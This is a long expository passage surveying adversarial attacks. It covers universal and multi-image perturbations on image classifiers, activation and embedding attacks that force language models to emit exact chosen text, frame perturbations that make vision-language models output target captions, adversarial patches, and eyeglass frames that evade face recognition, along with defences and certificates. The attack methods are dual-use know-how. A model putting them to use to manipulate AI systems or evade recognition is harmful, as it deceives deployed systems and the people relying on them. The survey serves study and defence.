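The same demand is modest in bits. Picking one label out of 1,000 takes about 9.97 bits, so picking 160 labels takes about 1,595. The perturbation has 150,528 adjustable numbers, or about 94 per bit. For comparison, *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found that language models can store about 3.6 bits per weight, which is about 340 times what the perturbation needs to store per number. Pixels and weights are not equivalent, but a shortage of adjustable numbers probably isn't what stopped Fort at 160.

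The toy model's weakest assumption is that the regions around different images are unrelated. Ye and colleagues' untargeted perturbation gave 93% of images the same label on VGG-16, which would be practically impossible if each image's label were drawn independently from 1,000. Their perturbation was optimised and the toy model is about random ones, but both act on the same kind of network.

Fort also tested how different images have to be for a single perturbation to send them to different labels. The test used 64 copies of one picture, each with its own random noise. When the noise was faint, no perturbation could do this for all 64. The copies became as easy to separate as 64 different pictures only when the noise reached a standard deviation of about 0.3, and by then the network gave the original label a probability of practically zero.

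Even if the images are independent, a large n doesn't require many regions around each of them. Suppose each of 160 images has one flat boundary nearby, with a different label on each side, and the boundaries face in unrelated directions. With 150,528 numbers to adjust, an attacker can always find a single perturbation that puts each image on whichever side the attacker chooses. There are then 2¹⁶⁰ possible combinations of labels, even though each image has only two regions around it. So 10⁴⁸⁰ is better read as a count of label combinations across the whole batch than as a count of regions around any one image.

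### What changes the number

Fort studied resolution by resizing the pictures to r × r pixels, adding a perturbation of the same resolution, and enlarging the result to 224 × 224 for the network. At higher resolutions, one perturbation could attack more images with a smaller ℓ∞ size and about the same ℓ2 length. Fort estimated by eye that the number of images grew in proportion to log r. The number of adjustable values grows much faster, in proportion to r², so a 224-pixel picture has 49 times as many as a 32-pixel one. Most of the extra pixels therefore seem to add very little room for constraints.

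Resolution has a similar effect on per-image attacks. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same photographs to several sizes and attacked a range of networks. Attacks needed less distortion as resolution rose. Forcing a particular wrong label took only modestly more distortion, and that difference also shrank. Several earlier proofs derive such results from high-dimensional geometry alone, but they assume that each class is spread fairly smoothly through image space. The researchers found that real classes occupy a shrinking share of that space as resolution rises, so the proofs don't establish that geometry alone explains the effect. The 2026 study doesn't determine how much is due to geometry and how much to the design of the networks.

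Multi-attacks were less effective when they had to work against several networks at once. Fort trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, averaged the scores of some or all of them, and attacked 128 images together. The more networks Fort averaged, the fewer images were classified as their target classes.

Training on random labels had the opposite effect. Fort trained one ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with the real labels and another with shuffled labels. The network trained on shuffled labels was easier to attack at a given perturbation size, and a single perturbation could attack more images at once. A network that has memorised arbitrary labels presumably divides image space more finely, which would fit the region count. But both networks had the same number of inputs and outputs, so the room for constraints must depend on what a network has learned as well as on its dimensions.

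Replacing the photographs with random noise of the same mean and spread made no visible difference. But noise could not replace photographs in Zhang and colleagues' universal attack, which had to work on new pictures.

### How much output a controlled number can fix

An image classifier is poorly suited to testing how far this control extends, because its output carries only about 10 bits. Language models can produce output of any length. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and convert each token into a list of d numbers, called its activations. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) perturbed the activations of the first a tokens of a random text to make the model continue it with an exact sequence of t randomly chosen tokens.

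The longest continuation that succeeded half the time followed the rule

t ≈ κfa/n,

where f is the share of the activation numbers that the attacker may change and κ is a constant for each model. The n in the denominator is the number of texts that one perturbation must continue, each in its own way. Fort tested n up to 8. Doubling the number of texts halved the length the attacker could dictate for each, as if the perturbation held a fixed stock of control.

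| Model | Numbers per token, d | Output tokens fixed per input token, κ | Numbers needed per output token, d/κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 14.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 24.4 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 47.9 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.1 |

Fort expected κ to rise in proportion to d. Within the Pythia family it roughly does, except that the largest model has a lower κ than the next largest. But κ ranges from 43 to 128 across three models with the same d, so here too dimension is only part of the explanation.

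These models have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens, so specifying one output token takes 15.6 bits. On Pythia-1.4B, the attacker determines about one bit of output for each number they control, roughly 90 times the rate in the image experiment. Either 160 images was far below the limit, or pixels give much weaker control than activations do.

Fort also tried replacing whole input tokens on Pythia-70M, which gives the attacker far fewer possibilities. Controlling one output token took about eight replaced tokens. If each activation number counts as 16 bits, the attacker needs about 22 bits of input per bit of output when perturbing activations and 8 when replacing tokens. These rates are within a factor of three of each other, which is some evidence that the amount of freedom the attacker has matters more than its form.

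Later work found similar rates with a different method. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) optimised a single input vector so that an unmodified language model would reproduce a chosen text from it. With one vector, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 1,568 tokens of a book, or 792 tokens of random words. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Kuratov and colleagues estimate that, on random words, one vector supplied 4,541 bits to this model and 2,265 to the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. The two models' vectors contain 4,096 and 2,048 numbers respectively, so the rate is about 1.1 bits per number for both.

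Kuratov and colleagues counted a text as reproduced if the model predicted 99% of its tokens correctly when given the correct text before each one. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found that this test can be misleading, because the remaining errors tend to fall on the first two tokens, and a model continuing from its own output then immediately departs from the text. They instead lengthened the target one token at a time, adding a token only after the model had reproduced all the previous ones without error. Under this stricter test, a single vector still encoded an average of 1,438 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B.

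When many texts share part of such a solution, good solutions can still exist, but the optimiser finds them less often. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, used two vectors to make a model output a whole text in one pass. When they shared one vector among 256 texts and gave each text its own second vector, the best of ten attempts still reproduced 99% to 100% of the tokens. The average attempt fell from 98% to between 83% and 86%, depending on which vector was shared.

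### A list of known inputs and a rule for new ones

The multi-attack on images provides little evidence about how much larger a perturbation must be when many inputs share it. Fort set no size limit and describes the ℓ∞ sizes as "pretty large" compared with the usual 8/255, even at the highest resolution. The language-model attack had no size limit either. When Park and colleagues gave universal and per-image perturbations the same size limit, the universal ones failed on some images and the per-image ones failed on none. Enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures are also blurry and unlike ImageNet images, so their labels may be unusually easy to change.

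A larger difficulty is that a multi-attack only has to work on the images used to compute it. Fort assigned the labels at random, so a new photograph has no correct target label and success on it isn't defined. The perturbation fits a particular set of image-label pairs, much as a network can memorise random labels for its training images. A universal perturbation must also work on photographs the attacker has never seen, so it needs a goal that applies to any image, such as making the classifier label everything a sea lion.

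Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model for telling 3s from 7s is highly vulnerable to universal perturbations but almost immune to multi-attacks. A perturbation shifts every image's score equally, so one that pushes a 3 across the boundary also pushes across every 3 that started closer to the boundary. The shared response that makes a universal perturbation possible is an obstacle to a multi-attack, which needs images to respond differently.

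The number of constraints is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is for an attacker to use one perturbation on many images. Specifying one target for all images takes 10 bits, compared with 1,595 for Fort's list of 160 targets, but the single target has to hold for an unlimited number of images. Fort gives one example of a perturbation that worked beyond its list. Adding it to a picture of a bird any whole number of times from 1 to 60 made a network label the picture a nematode, and the label persisted up to about 160 additions. The required labels in this example followed a simple rule, unlike those in the random lists.

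Fitting a text perfectly doesn't make a vector useful for anything else. Tarasov and colleagues placed a trained vector in front of the text it encoded and gave the model ordinary test questions. Accuracy dropped moderately on multiple-choice questions and collapsed when the model had to write its own answers. Vectors that encoded the same text equally well were also far apart and nearly at right angles to each other. Tarasov and colleagues call the mechanism "brittle steering".

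Since one perturbation can fit arbitrary labels on 160 images, success on a base set that small is weak evidence of success on other images. Hayes and Danezis learned universal perturbations for CIFAR-10 from only 50 images and fooled a ResNet-101 on 17.1% of new ones. With 10,000 images, a fifth of the training set, the rate was 80.2%, and using most or all of the set made little further difference. Shafahi and colleagues found that attacks on ImageNet improved markedly once the base set had more images than there were classes. Metzen and colleagues had expected overfitting because a universal perturbation has as many dimensions as the picture, and they proposed, among other remedies, optimising a small tile and repeating it across the picture.

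The number of images needed depends heavily on the optimiser. With 500 ImageNet images, the method in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (2023) fools AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19 on about 90% of new images, close to its result with 10,000. Beyond a certain number, more images stop helping. The method in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* beats a standard gradient method by 3 to 11 points with 10,000 images and by 8 to 45 points with 500. Many different perturbations can work on a small set of images, and some optimisers are much better than others at finding one that also works on new images.

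Some attacks assign targets by class, which falls between using one target for every image and using a separate target for each. *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) moves images from chosen classes to a chosen label, and describes the task as harder when there are several source classes. In *Semantic Router*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) gave each class its own target, so the targets varied but still followed a rule that could be tested on new images. They attacked models that describe pictures in words and counted a success only if the output matched the target exactly. The perturbation was a frame six pixels wide around the picture, and pixels in the frame could take any value. Each cell in the table gives the success rate on the images used to compute the perturbation, then on new images.

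| Classes, each with its own target | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95%, 93% | 100%, 98% |
| 4 | 93%, 61% | 100%, 81% |
| 6 | 85%, 53% | 96%, 64% |
| 8 | 55%, 26% | 96%, 61% |

On InternVL3, the frame could still meet eight different demands almost perfectly on known images, but its success on new images fell by more than a third. The size of the base set mattered just as much. On LLaVA, a frame computed from ten images succeeded on all of them but on only 10% of new ones. A frame computed from 50 images succeeded on 96% of them and 95% of new ones.

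Li and colleagues propose that the perturbation first moves the internal features of all pictures to a distant region, and that the remaining differences between the pictures then steer them to separate targets. When they added the perturbation to a black image, its features fell in the middle of the cluster formed by the perturbed photographs, which supports the first step. This explanation resembles Zhang and colleagues' account, in which a universal perturbation overrides the photograph, except that here enough of the photograph remains to determine the target. Li and colleagues present their explanation as qualitative because it relies on a linear approximation with sizeable errors.

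They also prove a limit on such attacks. An image encoder can magnify the difference between two pictures only up to some maximum factor. If the targets are farther apart than that allows, no single perturbation can move both pictures to their targets. Very similar pictures therefore can't be sent to very different targets, which is the limit Fort ran into with faintly noisy copies of one picture.

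With four targets on LLaVA, Li and colleagues widened the frame from six pixels to eight. Success on new images rose from 64% to 93%, while success on the known images fell only slightly, from 97% to 94%. Surprisingly, the extra adjustable numbers mostly helped the perturbation work on pictures it had not been fitted to, though they might have been expected to encourage memorising.

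## Is the lower success only a budget split among images?

Fort's multi-attacks used one perturbation to give each of 160 images its own wrong label, but the perturbation had no size limit. Park and colleagues found that under an equal limit, per-image perturbations work on every image, while universal ones fail on some. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) reports that per-image perturbations also did better against detectors of AI-generated images. One shared perturbation, confined to a band of the image, made a detector accept about 35% of fakes as real.

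The lower success may be only a budget split. Each image needs a push in its own direction, the universal perturbation is the sum of many small pushes, and some images get too little. Sharing would then give a weaker exploit of the same kind. Alternatively, sharing may change which exploit the optimiser finds. Fort's counting argument suggests a budget split, because every added image uses up some of the room. But if decision boundaries share directions, one push can work on many images, and there is less need to split the budget. Park and colleagues think that a shared perturbation differs in nature from a per-image one.

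### What an even split would predict

The 2016 results are already evidence against the simplest version of the split. Suppose the boundaries near the 10,000 images of the base set are flat, each 50 from its image (the earlier estimate for CaffeNet), with mutually perpendicular normals. To cross one of them, a perturbation needs a component of at least 50 along that boundary's normal. The squares of its components along perpendicular directions add up to at most its squared length, 2,000², or 4,000,000. Each crossing uses at least 50², or 2,500, of that, so the perturbation can cross at most 1,600 boundaries, or 16%.

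Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fooled CaffeNet on 85.4% of the base set and 85.6% of the validation images, which had no share of the budget. The distance of 50 is approximate, but perpendicular boundaries would allow such a rate only if the distance were below 22.

Park and colleagues tested this explanation with the mislabelling experiment, in which a new network learns from perturbed pictures and then classifies ordinary ones. If two images share a budget of 6.0 and each gets half, accuracy should be close to that from per-image perturbations with a budget of 3.0. Instead, perturbations shared by random pairs of images gave an accuracy of 57.1%, while per-image perturbations of size 3.0 gave 76.6%, slightly more than the 74.5% at the full 6.0.

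Halving the length shrinks each image's perturbation more than a split requires. Two perpendicular perturbations of length 4.2 add up to one of length 6.0, so each image could have 4.2 rather than 3.0. A new network learns about equally well from per-image perturbations of length 3.0 and 6.0, so it would presumably learn about as well from those of length 4.2.

However, the test covers only pairs of images. Splitting the budget among 16 images would leave each with between 0.4 and 1.5, and Park and colleagues report no per-image result for budgets that small. Crawford and colleagues found that at very small budgets many per-image attacks exploit flaws of one network, so a new network would learn little from them. A shrinking share of the budget could therefore explain some of the drop in success when many images share a perturbation, even though it doesn't explain the drop for two.

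### From one image to 256

Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger base sets, keeping the budget at 6.0.

| Images sharing one perturbation (K) | Accuracy of the new network on ordinary photographs | Loss compared with K = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | none |
| 2 | 57.1% | 17.4 points |
| 4 | 61.3% | 13.2 points |
| 8 | 57.4% | 17.1 points |
| 16 | 34.3% | 40.2 points |
| 32 | 21.8% | 52.7 points |
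| 256 | 19.1% | 55.4 points |

These figures measure how much another network can learn from a perturbation, not how often the perturbation fools the original network. The training images again include only successful attacks. A perturbation could fool the original network on all 16 images of its base set and still belong in the 34.3% row.

Accuracy drops by 17 points when the base set grows from one image to two, shows no clear trend up to eight images, and drops by another 23 points between eight and 16. Some of the first drop may come from tuning, because the single-image result of 74.5% is the best over a range of training settings, while larger base sets all used one fixed setting. Tuning is unlikely to account for all 17 points, since fully universal perturbations gave 23.2% with tuning, only about four points more than the last row of the table.

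In the perturbations towards "bird", the recognisable shapes become obvious only from about 64 images, when most of the learnable signal has already gone. Accuracy falls by less than three points between 32 and 256 images. So an attack does not simply exchange learnable signal for recognisable shapes as K grows.

The shortcut of detecting one recurring pattern might explain low accuracy at large K, but it is unlikely to explain it at K = 2, where only two images share each perturbation. Park and colleagues suggest that a shared perturbation has to interact with different non-robust features in different images. This agrees with the idea, from the work on dominant features, that a per-image perturbation forms features only in combination with its own image. The parts of a perturbation that depend on one image are therefore of little use on another.

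The second photograph need not be very different, since restricting the base set to one broad class or one breed raised accuracy only slightly. Park and colleagues also built base sets from many altered versions of one image. The resulting perturbations had fainter patterns like those of universal ones, and they carried over less well than perturbations computed from different images.

### Misses that came from weak algorithms

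Success rates need a separate explanation, and the optimisers account for much of it. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* compares attacks from a nine-year period at the original paper's budget, an ℓ∞ size of 10 out of 255. The table shows the fooling rate on ImageNet, averaged over AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152.

| Year | How the attack computes the perturbation | Average fooling rate |
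|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Small steps across the boundary, one image at a time | 82.5% |
| 2018 | A second network generates perturbations | 87.1% |
| 2020 | Gradient steps over batches, using the Adam optimiser | 92.9% |
| 2021 | Gradient steps on a loss based on cosine similarity | 94.2% |
| 2022 | A universal attack combined with per-image ones | 94.9% |
| 2023 | Gradients summed over many small batches | 95.0% |
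| 2025 | Gradient steps against slightly altered networks and images | 95.9% |

The share of images that the perturbation fails to fool has fallen from 17.5% in 2016 to 4.1%. At least three quarters of the misses in 2016 were therefore due to the algorithm, since the same budget allowed a perturbation that fools that many more images. Progress has since slowed. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, which introduced the 2023 attack, reports an average fooling rate of 95.9% for it, which would mean no improvement in 2025. The evolutionary search that Wang and colleagues published in 2026 uses a different size limit, so its results aren't directly comparable with these.

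The 2023 paper also explains why earlier gradient attacks fell short. Suppose one batch of images gives a slope of 0.70 for some colour value and the next batch gives −0.01. Signed gradient steps ignore the sizes of the slopes, so the program moves the value up and then down by the same amount, leaving it where it began. Yet raising the value would help the attack a lot on the first batch and barely hurt it on the second.

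This is a kind of competition between images, but it comes from the update rule. Very large batches make the gradients steadier, though in the paper's tests they also lowered the fooling rate on new images. The 2023 attack instead makes a trial run through many small batches, adds up their gradients without discarding their sizes, and takes one signed step at the end.

The 2025 attack deliberately makes the task harder. Before each update, it slightly adjusts the network's weights so that the network classifies the clean images in the batch more confidently, then adjusts the images with the same aim. It updates the perturbation using the altered network and images, then returns to the original network for the next batch. The maximum size of these adjustments increases over the run.

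With 500 base images, this attack beat the 2023 one by an average of 12.1 points, even though its perturbation had to work against many altered networks. If every extra requirement simply used up budget, the perturbation should have been weaker. But the requirements are all very similar, so their main effect is probably to stop the optimiser from fitting quirks of the base images.

Fooling rates count any changed label. Better optimisers have helped less with targeted attacks, which must produce a chosen label. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, tested several attacks on the same networks, with eight random targets for each attack. On ResNet-50, the 2020 attack produced the chosen label on 71% of images and the 2023 attack on 72%. The rates were 70% and 81% on VGG-19, and 58% and 64% on GoogLeNet.

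A universal attack that aims for a particular label thus fails on between a fifth and a third of images. Targeted per-image attacks succeeded on every image in the experiments by Park and colleagues, although their network had only ten classes. At these budgets, sharing one perturbation across images lowers the success rate only slightly when any error counts, but considerably more when the error has to be a specific one.

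### The accuracy that a defence gives up

Another way to compare universal and per-image perturbations is to measure how much accuracy on clean photographs a network loses by resisting each. A network resists an attack partly by ignoring the patterns the attack uses, which lowers accuracy when those patterns are useful. If both kinds of perturbation used the same patterns, resisting either should lower accuracy by about the same amount.

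Training a network to resist per-image attacks greatly reduces its accuracy on clean images. On Park and colleagues' ten-class version of ImageNet, the ordinary network classified 95.7% of clean images correctly, and the adversarially trained ones about 87%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 94.8% to 80.0%. Under attack, the trained networks still classified only about 60% of the ImageNet images and about 51% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly.

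Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to defend VGG-F against universal perturbations by training it on perturbed images. They computed ten perturbations, added a randomly chosen one to each of half the training images, and trained the network for five more passes over the data. A newly computed perturbation then fooled it on 76.2% of images, compared with 93.7% before. When they repeated the procedure with ten new perturbations, the rate rose to 80.0%. Further rounds never brought it below 76.2%.

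Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey that this teaches a network to withstand a fixed set of perturbations, whereas adversarial training against per-image attacks keeps computing new ones. According to the survey, Mummadi and colleagues corrected this in 2019 with shared adversarial training, which computes a new universal perturbation for each batch. It takes about 20 times as much computation as ordinary training. Universal adversarial training, by Shafahi and colleagues, avoids most of that extra computation by updating one perturbation alongside the weights.

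Xu and Singh (2024) report in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* that on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, a network with universal adversarial training classifies 94.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 87.3% for one with per-image adversarial training. A later variant that keeps a separate perturbation for each class reaches 94.9%. Shafahi and colleagues' undefended network reached 95.2%, so universal training lowers clean accuracy by about one point and per-image training by about eight.

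Recent results for targeted attacks show a similar difference. Sun and colleagues compared several defences, and the table gives averages over six or seven networks. Its middle columns show how often a perturbed image gets the attacker's label and how often it gets the correct one.

| Defence | Built against | Attacker's label | Correct label | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 79.4% | 12.6% | |
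| Fine-tuning on ten known perturbations | Universal attacks | 22.3% | 47.6% | 0 points |
| Selective feature regeneration | Universal attacks | 1.1% | 46.8% | 2.2 points |
| Democratic Training | Universal attacks | 2.8% | 69.3% | 2 points |
| TRADES, a form of adversarial training | Per-image attacks | 2.2% | 81.6% | 11.0 points |
| DensePure, which removes noise from the input | Any perturbation | 1.0% | 80.2% | 12.1 points |

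The low-compute defences stop the attacker from getting the chosen label, but they leave more errors of other kinds. The reported results may also be too favourable. Sun and colleagues describe computing the perturbations before repairing the networks, which suggests that they tested each repaired network against old perturbations. The method in the fine-tuning row is close to the 2016 recipe, which did little against a newly computed perturbation.

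The ease of defending against universal perturbations does not by itself rule out a split budget. If a universal perturbation were a sum of weak per-image ones, a network would only have to withstand weak per-image attacks, which should also be easy. The way Democratic Training works is better evidence. Sun and colleagues treat the outputs of a hidden layer as probabilities p and compute their entropy, −Σ p log p, which is low when a few neurons dominate.

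Images with a universal perturbation produced much lower entropy in the deeper layers than clean images did, close to the entropy of the perturbation alone. The defence alters clean images until they produce low entropy, then trains the network to classify them correctly. This takes about 19 minutes and at most 5% of the training data, and the defender doesn't need to compute a universal perturbation.

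After the repair, the average difference in entropy between clean and perturbed images fell from 16.7% to 0.2%. If universal perturbations were just weaker versions of per-image ones, a repair aimed only at dominance would probably not be enough. In the earlier correlation analysis, the photograph still accounted for most of the output under a per-image attack, so this defence would have much less to suppress.

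### Certificates

A defence that survives every known attack may still fail against a better one. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can reduce accuracy on a given set of images below a stated value. The first certificates for universal perturbations came from Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*. They start from a method for per-image attacks and change its last step:

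1. For each image and each wrong label j, compute a lower bound on the margin, which is the true label's score minus the score for j. The bound has the linear form a · δ + b and holds for every δ within the budget.
2. For a per-image certificate, find the worst δ for each image separately. Under an ℓ∞ budget, this lowers the bound to b − ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in a. If the result is above zero for every wrong label, no perturbation can change the prediction.
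3. For a universal certificate, search for the single δ that leaves the fewest images with all their bounds above zero.

The last step is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. The number of these 0-or-1 variables depends on the number of images and classes, not on the size of the network, which keeps the program practical. The table gives three of the results, each for sets of 100 images.

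| Network and budget | Certified against per-image attacks | Certified against universal attacks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training, 8/255 | 40.7% | 52.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training, 32/255 | 54.3% | 67.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, 3/255 | 28.7% | 33.0% |

Both columns use the same networks and linear bounds, so the whole gain comes from requiring one δ for all 100 images. Both columns are only lower limits, so the true gap between the two kinds of attack could be larger or smaller. On the largest MNIST network, both certificates fell to 0% at the same budgets, which mostly reflects how loose the bounds become in a big network.

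The guarantee should get stronger as more images share the perturbation, because one δ for 1,000 images can do no more harm than ten separate ones, each fitted to 100 of them. On the MNIST network with ordinary training, at a budget of 6 out of 255, Zeng and colleagues certified 78.7% of images in sets of 100. With 1,000 images, they could guarantee 84.7% for the whole population of digits with 90% confidence. Their formula allows about 3.5 points for sampling error, so they must have certified about 88% of those 1,000 images.

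Xu and Singh use a later and tighter verifier called RACoon, but they apply it to only five images at a time. Their certified figures therefore understate how well a network withstands a perturbation that has to work on thousands. Their main contribution is a training method, CITRUS, which relies on the fact that a universal perturbation has to harm more than one image. For each image in a batch, CITRUS trains the network to withstand the perturbations computed for the other images, but not the one computed for that image. To make the result provable, it puts a small box around each perturbed image and follows the range of possible values through every layer.

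The table compares training methods on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 out of 255.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Certified against universal attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Per-image certified training, three methods | 48.9–52.8% | 39.1–41.6% |
| CITRUS | 63.1% | 39.9% |
| CITRUS, with each image's own perturbation added | 50.2% | 40.1% |
| Per-image adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% |
| Universal adversarial training | 94.3% | 0.9% |

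The figures in the last two rows are near zero because the verifier's bounds are too loose to prove much about networks that weren't trained to keep them tight. They don't show that those networks fail under attack. Obtaining certificates still greatly reduces clean accuracy, by about 30 points for CITRUS compared with universal adversarial training. CITRUS's advantage over per-image certified training is smaller in easier settings. With a budget of 2 out of 255, it classified 83.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 79.8% for the best per-image method.

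The third row shows the effect of also defending each image against its own perturbation. Adding that requirement to CITRUS lowered clean accuracy by 13 points and raised certified accuracy against universal attacks by only 0.2. Xu and Singh found that the training loss from an image's own perturbation was far larger than the losses from the other images' perturbations added together. Most of the gap in clean accuracy between CITRUS and per-image certified training therefore seems to come from defending against perturbations that harm one image much more than the rest. An attacker who needs a universal perturbation cannot rely on these.

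## Patches and physical objects that must work from many views

A perturbation in an image file reaches the network exactly as the attacker computed it, but printing changes the colours slightly, and the printed pattern's appearance in a photograph depends on the angle, distance and light. Even if only one object carries the pattern, the network receives different pixel values in every photograph, and the pattern has to work in most of the photographs.

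A physical adversarial object must work across many views, whereas a universal perturbation must work across many photographs. Meeting one requirement does not guarantee meeting the other. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, mention preliminary experiments in which universal perturbations were no more inherently robust to changes of view than per-image ones.

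### Averaging over random views

Athalye and colleagues introduced a method called expectation over transformation, which optimises the average result over random views. If x is the original object, x′ the altered one and t the target label, the attacker looks for the x′ that maximises the average over views v of

log P(t | v(x′)) − λ · d(v(x′), v(x)).

Each function v renders the object as a picture with a particular rotation, position, lighting and camera noise. P is the probability the network gives to the target. The distance d measures how different the two pictures look, and λ sets how heavily the attacker penalises that difference. Since minus log P is the cross-entropy, the first term is the objective of a targeted universal perturbation, with views in place of photographs.

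They tested the method on flat photographs, on computer renderings of ten 3D objects with 20 targets each, and on two 3D-printed objects. The size column gives the ℓ2 distance per pixel in a colour space where equal distances look about equally different to people.

| What carries the pattern | Target label | Correct label | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat photographs, simulated views | 96.4% | 0.9% | 0.000056 |
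| 200 rendered objects, simulated views | 83.4% | 1.1% | 0.0059 |
| Printed turtle, target "rifle", 100 photographs | 82% | 2% | |
| Printed baseball, target "espresso", 100 photographs | 59% | 10% | |

The changes to the rendered objects were about 105 times as large as those to the flat photographs, yet they succeeded less often. The photographs were rotated by at most 22.5 degrees, while the objects could face in any direction. Athalye and colleagues observe that a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation. The factor of 105 is only a rough measure of this effect, because they chose λ differently in the two experiments and a texture wrapped around an object differs from a flat picture in other ways.

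When the attack misses its target from some view, the network is usually still wrong about the object. When it did not classify the turtle as a rifle, it most commonly classified it as a revolver, holster or assault rifle. It often classified the baseball as coffee or a bakery. The patterns evidently contain something the network associates with a group of related classes.

### A sticker that beats a picture of a toaster

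Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, required a single pattern to work on many scenes and from many views. Their patch p maximises the average of

log P(t | A(p, x, l, v))

over photographs x, locations l and transformations v such as rotation and rescaling, where A pastes the transformed patch onto the photograph. The formula has no penalty for changing pixels, so the only limit is on the patch's area.

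In their demonstration, VGG-16 classified a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook as "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put a printed sticker on the table, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. They also tested each patch size on 400 random photographs, placing the patch at random. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) summarise the results for attacks on known networks by saying that a patch has to cover about 10% of the picture to succeed in about 90% of the tested conditions.

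As a control, Brown and colleagues pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which was much less effective than the patches. The picture hides as much of the scene as a patch of the same size, so covering other objects cannot fully explain the patch's advantage. Karmon and colleagues note that these patches look somewhat like their target class, but resemblance cannot fully explain the advantage either, because a photograph of a toaster looks more like one. The patch must contain something that pushes the network's output toward "toaster" more strongly than a toaster's actual appearance does.

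The sticker is therefore somewhat recognisable, but its effect is still extreme. It works on almost any scene, and the network was more confident in the wrong answer than it had been in the right one. Using one pattern on many inputs may make it look more like its target, but that alone doesn't make the attack weaker.

Brown and colleagues attribute the effect to how image classifiers learn. A photograph may show several things but has only one label in the training data, so the network has to pick out the most salient item. A patch can be far more salient than any real object. Their explanation resembles the one in which a universal perturbation overrides the photograph.

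Karmon and colleagues tested Brown and colleagues' salience idea by calculating which pixels would have to change for the network to give the correct label again. Many of those pixels were outside the patch, and in some pictures almost none were inside it. They took this as evidence against the idea, but it is weak evidence because the easiest way to reverse an answer need not involve the pixels that caused it. Strengthening a whale's outline could restore "whale" even if the patch alone had produced "baseball".

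### The same area, for one picture or for many

Brown and colleagues point out that universal patches need far more area than attacks on one image, and cite an attack that changes a single pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture. But that attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, and CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny. Karmon and colleagues provide a much closer comparison, because they used patches of the same 42 × 42 pixel size for attacks on single images and on many images. Each patch covers about 2% of the picture and avoids the main object. The target network was Inception-v3, trained on ImageNet.

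In some tests, Karmon and colleagues let the patch's values go beyond the range that a screen or printer can produce. They compare such patches to shining a very bright torch into someone's eye. The universal patches had to work on 100 new photographs.

| Result | One picture, any values | Many pictures, any values | Many pictures, real colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target label, at least 90% confidence | 79% | 43% | 28.3% |
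| Target label, any confidence | 91% | 89% | 74.1% |
| Any label except the original | 98% | 100% | 78.9% |

The first two columns have the same rules, so comparing them shows roughly how much less effective a patch is when it must work on many pictures. The universal patch gets its target label almost as often as a single-image patch, but it reaches 90% confidence only about half as often. The comparison is imperfect because the single-image patches had randomly chosen targets and the universal ones had 14 fixed targets. The target matters a lot. Baseball was easy and volcano was hard, perhaps because a volcano's overall shape is difficult to fit into a small square.

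Confidence also depends on where the patch is. The universal patches with unrestricted values reached 90% confidence an average of 83% of the time across positions over the whole picture, including on top of the main object. The 43% in the table is for patches in the bottom right corner.

Patches made for one picture were so fragile that moving one by a single pixel made the network return to the original label with high confidence. A patch made for many pictures less often made the network confident in the target label, but it still worked almost anywhere in the picture. Patches made this way also looked different, and when limited to real colours, many contained fur, eyes or the target's overall shape.

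### Glasses for many wearers

In *Adversarial Generative Nets*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018) attacked face recognition with patterned eyeglass frames. They trained one network to generate frames that cause recognition errors and a second to tell those frames from real designs, so the first network also had to make its frames look ordinary.

When they made frames for a particular person and digitally added them to that person's photograph, the face recogniser always failed to identify the wearer. They then trained the generator on several people and tested its frames on other people. The two larger face recognisers in the study could each identify 143 people.

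With frames based on five people, a choice of five pairs of glasses let more than half of the remaining people avoid recognition. With frames based on 100 people and a choice of ten pairs, 92% avoided recognition by one face recogniser and 94% by the other. A person counts as a success if any of the ten pairs works, so these are not success rates for a single pair. Sharif and colleagues also used the test photographs to pick the best combination of pairs, so the figures are somewhat optimistic.

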